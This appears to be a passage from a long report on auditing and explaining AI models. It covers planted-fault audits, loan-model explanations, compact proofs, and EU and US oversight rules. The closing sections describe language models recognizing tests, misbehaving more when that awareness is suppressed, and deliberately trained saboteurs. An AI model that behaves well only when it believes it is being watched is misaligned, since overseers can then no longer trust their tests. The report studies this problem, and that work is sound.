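All of these results come from faults added on purpose, usually through brief extra training on examples of a single behavior. Faults that arise in ordinary training may be more spread out inside the model and harder to find. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* gives some reason to worry, since one of its methods isolates planted behaviors by keeping only the main direction in which the extra training changed the parameters. A fault that developed over the whole of training may have no such direction, and investigators often have no earlier version of the model without the fault to compare it with.

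Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection. They planted three harmless habits in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to mention submarines when discussing the military. They planted the habits using seven training methods, and adjusted most of the models so that those with the same habit showed it about equally often. How easy a habit was to detect still varied greatly with the training method, and the ranking of the methods changed from one habit to another.

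In one method, the researchers mixed the habit into part of the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. Activation oracles identified the habit in these models 10.8% of the time, compared with an average of 41.1% across all the methods of planting it. This is the best evidence that common test models make detection look too easy, although the models had only about a billion parameters and the habits were trivial.

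Zhong and colleagues reply that failures still count, because a tool that can't find a simple planted rule is unlikely to find a subtle fault in a real model. That is a good argument as long as planting makes faults easier to find, but planting doesn't always do that. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting can damage a model's general abilities, and that the logit lens revealed less in damaged models. Across 19 models with the habits that Szablewski and colleagues had used, the rank correlation between general knowledge and how much the logit lens revealed was 0.76. A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore have worked on an undamaged one.

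A planted fault may also be too weak to be a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, and the paper's method worked on all of them. Reports of detection rates should separate missed faults that hardly ever appear from missed faults that are obvious, because these are different kinds of failure.

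Researchers can also test tools on behavior that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* collected unexpected behaviors from ordinary models, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading names in the prompt. An AI predictor then judged whether an edit to the prompt would change the behavior, and the researchers ran the model on the edited prompt to check. They gave some predictors one of three tools that read internal activity, each of which had helped investigators find planted faults. None of the tools helped predictors do better than they did by reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the behavior and its cause, but almost never the causal link between them.

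This is a reason not to assume that success on planted faults will carry over, although the test was slightly different. The predictors had to judge a cause that somebody else had proposed, and both the cause and the behavior were usually already visible in the conversation. A tool that doesn't help with that task could still point to a fault that nobody had thought of. Anthropic's automated auditors did find unplanted behaviors in Claude 4 before its release, but nobody knows how many others they missed, which is why researchers plant faults.

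The objection is weaker for the bank than for the developer of a large language model. Training a loan model is cheap, so the bank can change the outcomes recorded for one district in its past data and train a new model from scratch. The fault would then arise in the same way as one caused by bad records. The bank could repeat this with faults of different sizes and in different groups, and learn roughly how large a fault has to be before its auditors find it. It would still be testing only the kinds of fault that somebody at the bank had thought of.

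## Working from a whole-model account back to one decision

Suppose an audit has given the bank a tested account of how its loan model behaves in general. A rejected applicant then complains, and the bank has to explain that one rejection. Carrillo and colleagues called this step straightforward. It is for some models, but for fewer than one might expect.

### Formulas that explain every decision

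Some models are so simple that one formula explains everything they do. Take a model that calculates a score from three entries, with income and debt in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores zero or more:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.20 × years in job − 1

An applicant who earns £30,000, owes £20,000 and started their job two years ago scores −1.1, so the model rejects them. The average applicant scores 1.0. Multiplying each weight by the applicant's difference from the average accounts for the whole gap of 2.1:

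| Entry | Weight | This applicant | Average applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£ thousands) | 0.05 | 30 | 40 | −0.5 |
| Debt (£ thousands) | −0.10 | 20 | 10 | −1.0 |
| Years in job | 0.20 | 2 | 5 | −0.6 |

These contributions are exactly the applicant's SHAP values, and they can be computed without sampling or a surrogate model. The formula also gives exact counterfactuals. With everything else the same, the model would have approved the applicant at an income of £52,000, a debt of £9,000, or seven and a half years in the job.

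Even with the formula, we have to choose what to compare an applicant's income with. This person's income lowered the score by 0.5 compared with the average applicant's income, but raised it by 1.5 compared with no income. Both statements are true, so anyone explaining the decision has to specify the comparison.

A generalized additive model works in the same way, but it has a curve for each feature instead of a single weight:

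score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A feature's contribution to one decision is the height of its curve at the applicant's value for that feature. Developers can also add terms for pairs of features, and a reader can view each term as a colored grid. The earlier model x₁ × x₂, which average SHAP values failed to describe, is a single term of this kind.

### What a readable model showed about asthma

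The best-known additive model predicts whether patients will die of pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, opens with a mid-1990s project meant to help hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, they gave a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability.

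A system that learned readable rules, but was less accurate than the neural networks, learned the strange rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule correctly described the data, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they chose logistic regression because they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned.

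Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model had a curve for each of 46 features and a grid for each of 10 pairs of features. It ranked patients correctly 85.8% of the time, slightly better than two kinds of tree model that are much harder to read (84.6% and 84.9%). The asthma curve immediately showed the old problem. The curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspect the same cause. In a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said the 1990s networks had probably learned the pattern for chest pain too, but nobody had noticed because the rule-based system had no rule about it.

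Explanations of typical patients' scores could easily miss such a pattern. Suppose one patient in ten has asthma and it lowers the score by 0.3. Each curve averages zero across all patients, so asthma contributes −0.27 for patients who have it and +0.03 for everyone else. Explanations for nine patients in ten would therefore show asthma as a negligible factor. The asthma curve shows the full 0.3 drop however few patients have the disease.

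A readable model is also easy to edit. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a physician changed the asthma term so that patients with asthma had an average risk, and the researchers smoothed out a sudden rise in risk between ages 86 and 87. An edit like this corrects the prediction and the explanation for every affected patient. But deleting the asthma term might not be enough, because a related feature such as chronic lung disease could still lower some patients' predicted risk because of their better care. Another remedy, from *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), is to add a suitable feature closely correlated with asthma and retrain the model. Asthma by itself would then probably raise the predicted risk.

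### Surrogates that are right for the wrong reasons

When nobody can read the model itself, the general account is often a surrogate. A surrogate that agrees with the loan model on 95% of 10,000 decisions gets 500 wrong, and for those 500 applicants it explains a decision the model didn't make. The errors may also fall mostly on rejected applicants, who are the people who want explanations. The model rejects about 3,000 of the 10,000, so if all 500 errors are among them, the surrogate is wrong about one rejection in six. In an extreme case, a surrogate that never flags a payment as fraud agrees 95% of the time with a detector that flags 5% of payments.

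A bank that can run both its original model and the surrogate used to explain it can compare their outputs for an applicant who complains, and discard the surrogate's explanation if they differ. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that if a tenth of a surrogate's explanations are wrong, nobody can trust any of them, or the model they describe. That claim is too strong for a bank that can make this comparison.

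Rudin's other objection is harder to answer. A surrogate can make nearly the same predictions as the model while using different features, like the earlier surrogate that relied on the branch instead of the postcode. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race mattered in the linear model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems not to be linear, and age and criminal history are correlated with race. A surrogate could therefore predict its output fairly well from race even if COMPAS never used race directly. Changing one input at a time might reveal the mistake, but that requires access to the program.

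Rudin recommends calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" and, for important decisions, using models that people can read. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. The pneumonia results also support using readable models.

Rudin's claim that readable models are usually as accurate as complex ones applies mainly to tables with meaningful columns, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in recognizing images. And a court reviewing a decision made last year has to explain the model that made it, even if a better one was available.

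Will Fleisher's defense of surrogates as useful idealizations works better for explaining a model's overall behavior than for answering one applicant's complaint. An idealization may be wrong about cases its users don't care about, but a rejected applicant cares about their own case. A surrogate can still suggest a reason for the rejection, which the bank should then test by changing that applicant's entries and running the real model.

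### One applicant and two true generalizations

A general account may also consist of rules with exceptions. Unlike rules without exceptions, two such rules can both be true and still support opposite conclusions about the same case. Carl Hempel met this problem when he extended his theory of explanation to statistical laws. In his inductive-statistical explanation, we explain an event by showing that a statistical law and the facts of the case made it very likely. For example, we might explain a patient's quick recovery from a streptococcal infection by saying that the patient took penicillin, and that nearly everyone who does so recovers quickly. But some strains of the bacterium resist penicillin, and if the patient had one of these, another true law makes a quick recovery very unlikely.

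The reference-class problem is the question of which group to count a case in. Suppose 2,000 of the bank's 10,000 applicants earn more than £60,000, and the model approves 1,800 of them. It also rejects 450 of the 500 applicants who became self-employed in the past year. The rules "it approves 90% of high earners" and "it rejects 90% of the newly self-employed" are then both true. Fifty people belong to both groups, and the model could have approved or rejected all of them without changing either percentage.

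Hempel's answer was to use the most specific group that makes a difference to the probability. Doctors who try this soon find too few matching patients to estimate it. The pneumonia project had plenty of data on patients with asthma, but a doctor considering sending one home needed the death rate among those treated at home, and hospitals had rarely sent such patients home.

An auditor with access to the loan model doesn't run out of cases, because the most specific group is the application itself, and the auditor can run the model on it as often as necessary. But this only shows what the model decided. To find out which rule gives the reason, the auditor can change the applicant from self-employed to employed and run the model again. If the model now approves the application, being self-employed made the difference, and this applicant was an exception to the rule about high earners. A set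 of rules can prevent such conflicts by stating which rule takes priority, as the ExSum summaries do.

Averages can mislead in a similar way. A partial dependence plot shows what the model's average output would be if every applicant had the same value for one feature. Carrillo and colleagues describe how to explain a single prediction by reading the plot at that applicant's value. But the loan model scores renters on their savings and homeowners on other things. If a fifth of applicants rent, the plot for savings rises a fifth as steeply as it should for renters, and it should be flat for homeowners, so the slope is wrong for every applicant. An individual conditional expectation plot avoids this by drawing a separate line for each applicant. The partial dependence plot is the average of those lines. For a complaint, the auditor should look at the applicant's own line.

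### When one decision is harder to explain than the whole

A model's complete parameters determine every decision, but a person can't understand the decisions by reading them, so a computer has to extract a shorter explanation. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) studied how much computation this takes, and whether explaining one decision or the whole model takes more.

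One of their explanations is a sufficient reason, a set of entries that guarantees the decision whatever the other entries are. The version for the whole model is a set of features that always determines the output, so the model uses no others. Strictly, "it does not use postcode" means that all the features except postcode form such a set. The table shows how hard it is to find the smallest set in each case.

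| Type of model | For one decision | For the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Fast | Hard |
| Decision tree | Hard | Fast |
| Neural network | Harder still | Hard |

A method is "fast" if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is "hard" if, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, no method for solving it is fast in the worst case.

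For one decision by a linear classifier, a program can sort the feature values by how strongly they support the decision and keep the strongest until the others can no longer reverse it. Determining whether a feature matters to the whole model is harder, because even a feature with a tiny weight matters if some combination of the other features brings the score close enough to the threshold for it to change the decision. Checking for such a combination can mean searching an enormous number of them.

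For decision trees and neural networks, finding the shortest explanation is harder for one decision than for the whole model, because one decision can have a huge number of competing explanations. Suppose a model approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions. If an applicant meets all 20, any 10 of them are a sufficient reason, which gives 184,756 possible explanations. These are all the same size, but in other cases a program may have to search a list this long for the shortest. The whole model has exactly one sufficient set of features from which nothing can be removed, so a program can find it by trying to remove each feature in turn, in any order. For a neural network, checking whether a feature can be removed is hard, but the program needs only one check per feature.

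These results show that knowing the answer for the whole model may hardly help explain a single decision. In the example, the whole-model set contains all 20 conditions, so it doesn't help anyone choose among the 184,756 explanations for one applicant. But the results are about the worst case and about finding the shortest explanation. Following a single path through a decision tree gives a valid reason, even if it includes a few unnecessary questions. For all three types of model, it is also quick to check whether changing one yes-or-no entry would reverse one decision. Proving that changing it would never reverse any decision is hard for linear classifiers and neural networks.

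Explaining a single decision is not always easy with an additive model either. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that when the curves are smooth, a program can quickly calculate SHAP values for the score. In the worst case, it cannot do so for the yes-or-no decision based on that score, because a feature's contribution to the decision depends on how often the other features would push the score over the threshold. The calculation becomes manageable if each feature has only a few possible values and the weights are not too precise, as in a credit scorecard that awards whole points.

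### Proofs that use a model's mechanism

A mechanism claim could offer a better way back to single decisions, if somebody could prove that the mechanism determines them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, test an account of a mechanism by how much it shortens a proof about the model's accuracy over all inputs. Each of their proofs uses a program that reads the parameters and calculates a number b. They first prove that, for any model of this type, the program never overstates the accuracy:

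accuracy over all inputs ≥ b

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, trained to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies the number it attends to most.

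| Method of proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers as equally bad | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first. It works because the head takes a weighted average of its inputs, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. If the model is correct on the simple inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be correct on the inputs made by combining them. The third proof also uses the fact that the head gives little weight to numbers well below the largest. It assumes that the model always receives the most harmful of these numbers, which avoids checking each one. This saves more work, but the assumption is too pessimistic, so the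 guarantee is weaker.

Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle. The attention pattern in these models consists almost entirely of giving more weight to larger numbers. This effect is about 620 times stronger than the next pattern, so ignoring everything else causes only a small error. But the attention pattern comes from multiplying four tables of parameters. When the researchers simplified each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

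The same thing happens from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the rule

error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is about 295. The real errors may mostly cancel, but a proof can use that only if somebody can show why they cancel.

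### How far the proofs have scaled

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to 100 networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. They built an idealized version of each network that follows their account of the mechanism exactly. For each of the 14,400 possible inputs, they calculated how far the idealized network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other answer. They then calculated the most that the differences between the real and idealized networks could reduce this lead. If the lead is larger than that reduction, the real network is certain to answer correctly.

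This comparison connects the account of the whole model to one decision by showing, for each input, whether the mechanism guarantees the answer. A surrogate's 95% agreement with the model doesn't show which decisions the surrogate gets wrong. The proof took about a third of the time needed to run every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but nothing for about half. The researchers examined that half and found that many of the networks did not follow the supposed mechanism.

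An earlier account of the same task gave no guarantees for any network. Its proponents had tested it by intervening inside the network, but the results neither refuted it nor strongly supported it. Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network that the account could not possibly describe. A successful proof is therefore stronger evidence for an account than such interventions, though a proof may fail only because it is too pessimistic.

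*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a feedforward layer, which the transformers that picked the largest number did not have. The model they studied adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that each neuron in the layer computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that these areas add up to approximately the total area. This let them put an upper limit on the layer's error across all inputs without running the model on each one.

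All of these proofs required people to work out the mechanism by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the activity in many layers into one shared set of features. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gave a meaningful limit on the error within single feedforward layers, but not for the whole model.

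In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) reached the size of GPT-2 Small by removing the steps that rescale the model's internal activity, replacing the attention heads in the circuit with short programs, and adjusting the result. A solver then proved that a circuit with three edges chooses the correct closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The proof doesn't cover the original model or any other prompt. For a nearly identical task with brackets, no circuit was exact until it included all 144 attention heads. This method is closer to Rudin's advice than to explaining an existing model, because it replaces the model with one that people can check.

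*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from the single case instead. Its method takes a mechanism that researchers observed on one input and proves that it holds for every sufficiently small change to the numbers that represent that input inside the model. This works on pretrained transformers, but the range it guarantees for an explanation might not include even a rewording of the same prompt.

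## Matching the evidence to the overseer's task

No bank has a proof of this kind for its loan model, and few of the people responsible for the model would need one. An overseer is anyone who has to approve, monitor, correct or investigate a model. That includes the employee who answers a complaint, the validator who approves the model, the loan officer who can override it, and the investigator who looks into a failure. These overseers need different claims about the model and tend to make different mistakes.

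### Answering a complaint about one decision

In the European Union, a rejected applicant's right to an explanation currently rests mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The leading case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations of automated credit decisions* (2025) reports that the operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to CDBF, a Swiss center for banking law, the Vienna administrative court thought the minimum she should receive included the data and the mathematical formula behind her score.

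The CJEU (2025), the EU's highest court, ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation can include to what extent different data would have changed the result. A complex formula is not enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

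This is close to asking for a counterfactual explanation, which suits the task because the employee handling the complaint needs a claim about one decision, not about the model. For the earlier applicant who earned £30,000, the employee can enter £52,000, see the model approve the application, and report that. The applicant could get the same fact from the formula, but only by doing the algebra.

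The typical mistake is to answer with a general pattern, such as "we usually reject people with debts like yours", when something else decided this case. The employee should also consider what the answer implies for other people. If the model would have approved the same applicant at any address outside one district, this one case disproves the strict claim that the model does not use postcode, and the employee needs to tell the validator.

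Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It covers credit scoring. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by the Austrian social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) argue that the article reaches somewhat further than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. They read it as covering any use of a system's output that could substantially influence the result, even if a person makes the final decision.

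Explaining the system's role requires evidence about the bank's staff as well as its model. If loan officers overturn three in a thousand of the system's recommendations, the statement "a member of our staff made the decision" is true but misleading.

In July 2026, the European Union postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14 on transparency and human oversight. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay is limited to Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have kept its original date of 2 August 2026, before the postponed rules apply. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives that date.

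But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use when those rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterward. It is unclear, then, whether a rejected applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027, so the GDPR is the safer basis until that date.

### Approving a model for a particular use

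American bank regulators replaced their fifteen-year-old guidance on model risk in April 2026. The documents they withdrew include a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). The Federal Reserve issued the new text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), jointly with two other agencies. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not enforceable. Supervisors will criticize a bank only when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law (KPMG, 2026).

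The guidance divides validation into three parts:

- A review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, assumptions and data.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened, such as whether borrowers repaid.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

The agencies also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to object and senior enough to get something changed.

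Explanations fall under the first part. The agencies write that, for some models, "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical than examining the theory behind the design. They don't specify which measures to use or what the results must show. A bar chart of average SHAP values would qualify, even though such a chart can rank a feature last when every real output depends on it.

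A validator needs rule claims and reliance claims that specify the use, population and rate of exceptions. The typical mistake is to treat approval for one use as approval for another. For example, a bank might validate its model on personal loans of up to £10,000 and then use it for mortgages, where the applicants are different and errors cost more. According to the guidance, even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if misapplied. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, so it applies to the loan model but not to a chatbot that advises loan officers. The agencies plan to ask for information about those systems.

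### A validation file for the postcode claim

Suppose the bank wants its file to support the claim "the model does not use postcode". A validator could work through these steps:

1. Write down the exact claim before testing it. For example: "With every other entry unchanged, moving an applicant to any other district we serve would change the decision for fewer than one application in a thousand." The file should also name the version of the model and the period the applications come from.
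2. Follow the postcode through the code, from the application form to the model. If neither the postcode nor anything calculated from it reaches the model, the claim is true of every possible application, and nobody needs to explain a single decision. A field such as "average income in the area" counts as postcode here.
3. If the postcode does reach the model, draw 3,000 recent applications at random and run each one with a postcode from every district. With a hundred districts, that is 300,000 runs but only 3,000 independent cases. If no decision changes, the rule of three puts the share of applications that any of these postcodes could affect below 0.1%.
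4. Search where the random sample is thin. Try unusual applications, and ones close to the approval threshold, where even a small effect could reverse the decision. Record changes in the score as well as in the decision.
5. Use explanations to find leads. Compute SHAP values for postcode on real applications and on shuffled ones, pick out the largest instead of averaging them, and rerun those applications with other postcodes.
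6. Ask an independent colleague to attack the result. That colleague should also run the same tests on a copy of the model with a planted postcode fault, to confirm that the tests can find one.
7. Write the conclusion with its limits, and list the events that would reopen the question, such as retraining the model or adding a new district.

For the loan model that rejects everyone from one district, the third step would reveal the reliance on district within minutes. The model approves about 70% of applicants from elsewhere, so roughly 2,100 of the 3,000 decisions would change. For a simple claim that a model relies on some input, changing that input gives better evidence than explaining the output, and it takes much less work than reading hundreds of random explanations.

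Outcomes analysis would probably have missed this fault. It compares predictions with repayments, but the bank rejects everyone from the district, so there are no repayments to compare and the district's row in the table of results would be empty. A validator looking for high error rates would pass over that row instead of asking, as they should, why it is empty.

Monitoring could catch the fault quickly. If applicants from the district resembled everyone else, the chance of ten rejections in a row would be 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Even with a hundred districts, ten straight rejections of a district's first applicants should trigger an alert. Monitoring live decisions can also catch errors in the software around the model, which tests on a clean copy can't reveal.

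A clean file would still not show that the bank treats districts fairly, because the model could get the same information from the branch where somebody applied. Showing fairness requires a separate claim about how much approval rates differ between otherwise similar applicants. If the worry is that districts stand in for ethnic groups, the bank may need data on ethnicity, which EU law restricts. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended Act, describes a new Article 4a that gives companies a broader legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. The law firm Cooley says this is allowed only where strictly necessary. The validator could record in the file why cruder data, such as the ethnic makeup of each district, would not be enough.

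### Knowing when to step in

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system in use be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override or stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that include the system's tested accuracy, known circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups.

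Neither article requires anyone to describe the procedure a model has learned. A loan officer needs a rule claim about where the model fails. Suppose it makes mistakes on 2% of ordinary applications but on 30% of those from people who recently became self-employed, who are 5% of applicants. The overall error rate is 3.4%, but the officer can't use that figure to decide which cases to check. An officer who knows the rule can review only the newly self-employed 5% and see 44% of all the mistakes.

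Besides error rates for separate groups, the bank needs evidence that the officers act on the model's limitations, since knowing about a limitation helps only if someone acts on it. The bank can give them past applications with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong, and count how many errors they correct and how many correct decisions they wrongly overturn. Asking them whether they understand the model would be a poor substitute, because explanations can raise confidence much more than accuracy, as they did for Hong and Roth's volunteers.

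An operator's typical mistake is to accept a recommendation because its explanation sounds sensible. Another is to apply an error rate measured in testing to a case unlike any in the test. The operator needs a simple instruction to refer such cases to someone else, for example whenever an applicant requests a larger amount than any in the validation data.

### Finding the cause of an incident

Under Article 20, a provider that learns its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must "immediately investigate the causes". High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs for at least six months. These duties are also in the postponed part of the Act. Six months is short for lending, where a loan can take years to go bad, although financial law may require banks to keep records longer.

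An investigator needs to know what caused a single decision. Suppose a bank lends £200,000 to somebody who earns £30,000. The investigator runs the application through the model again, and the model rejects it. The investigator then finds in the log that the import software had added a zero to the applicant's income. An explanation computed from the original form would faithfully explain the rejection, but not the decision to lend. This is why Creel distinguishes between code and a particular run.

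Next, the investigator has to find out how far the problem extends, and the answer is a rule claim. Here that means searching the logs for other incomes that differ from those on the forms. The typical mistake is to stop at the first cause that fits the incident and fix only that. An investigator can also err the other way, by treating a one-off case as the model's normal behavior.

The bank needs a claim about the model's mechanism when it repairs the model internally, because removing one of two paths that cancel each other out would create a new fault. After any such repair, the bank should repeat the validation tests, not just recheck the case that caused the complaint.

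Lack of access is often the main obstacle, since outsiders can check very little from a sample of decisions and explanations. Since July 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to order companies to provide access to certain AI systems and explanations of them. It can also enter premises and question staff. These powers cover systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company, and those that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for overseeing a bank's own loan model.

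### Internal evidence in developers' safety reports

Developers of large language models have to decide whether a model is safe to release for millions of different uses, and a few have started to support that decision with evidence from inside the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) is an early example. The model often remarked that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested. Researchers identified patterns of internal activity connected with recognizing tests, suppressed them, and reran the behavioral tests. Misaligned behavior became more common in some cases, but Anthropic still concluded that this was its best-aligned model so far.

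The experiment checked whether one weakness in the behavioral tests could account for the model's good results, and found that it accounted for some of them. It did not explain why the model behaves well. This is a modest but sensible use of internal evidence, because suppressing a pattern and measuring the effect tests whether the pattern influences behavior. The result could still understate the problem if some of the model's awareness of tests survived the suppression.

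Outside evaluators have mostly had a different kind of evidence. When the research organization METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning traces, the text the model writes before answering, and answered questions about the model's development. Some traces included remarks that the model was probably being evaluated. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the routes METR had examined, partly because the model's measured abilities were too limited. Reasoning traces are usually hidden from the public, but they are still outputs, so they raise the same doubts about faithfulness as other stated reasons.

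By 2026, models' awareness of being tested had become harder to ignore. It affected many of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic said too little about the effect for anyone to correct the measured rates of misbehavior. The researcher who identified Anthropic's deliberately trained saboteurs relied on conversations, not internal activity. None of these assessments used an account of a model's mechanism to deduce that the model was safe. Their conclusions rested mainly on behavior, and internal evidence helped to show how far to trust that behavior.

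### Whether tested reliability is enough

Some philosophers and engineers think this is how it should be. People rely on many things that nobody fully understands, if they have been tested well. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and trials were a better guide to its use than a plausible theory would have been. Demanding to know the mechanism could even do harm if it led hospitals to choose a worse model over an accurate one because the worse one came with a comforting explanation.

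In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends a related position that requires reasons as well as reliability. Judges and officials justify decisions by giving their beliefs and aims, and nobody asks to see what happened in their brains. Zerilli argues that such an explanation is often enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, as long as it also lets people track the system's behavior. This approach follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer. Somebody who assumes that the computer knows the rules and wants to win can predict its moves far more easily than somebody studying its circuits.

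The second condition matters because GPT-5.2's stated reason in the moral dilemma about the car had the right form but did not track its behavior, and only further tests could reveal this. Zerilli also limits the argument to explanations that justify decisions, and says that controlling or improving a system is a separate aim. An engineer repairing a model therefore can't appeal to the argument.

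The best argument on the other side is that tests support conclusions only about conditions like those tested. The pneumonia models were accurate on hospital records but would have been dangerous to use in deciding whom to send home. More testing on the same records would only have made the hospital more confident in them. Language models add a difficulty that has no parallel in medicine. A model that recognizes tests may behave well only during them, whereas aspirin has the same chemistry inside and outside a trial. Such a model could have the same test results as a well-behaved one, and the difference between them would be in the mechanism.

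The pneumonia fault was visible in a curve relating asthma to risk, so defenders of reliability can rightly say that finding it required no account of the model's internal procedure. A reliance claim was enough to stop the mistake. A trial in the new setting could have measured the harm, but nobody would run that trial, and some failures are too rare or too harmful to wait for. Demichelis argues that complete transparency is impossible for neural networks. That is a good reason not to demand a complete account, but an overseer worried that a model can recognize tests needs only the part of the mechanism that distinguishes a test from real use.

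For the loan model, tested reliability seems sufficient because next month's applicants will mostly resemble last month's, the model cannot recognize an audit, and the bank can find and reverse many of its mistakes. Understanding mechanisms matters more for a language model that can act on its own, may recognize tests, and could do serious damage in a single action. But evidence about mechanisms is weakest for such models, since the proofs cover only tiny models and attribution graphs are readable for only a minority of prompts. The overseer therefore can't rely on either testing or knowledge of the mechanisms. It is reasonable to limit what the model can do, for example with ordinary code that blocks large payments unless a person approves them, so that safety depends less on claims about the model that nobody can yet support.
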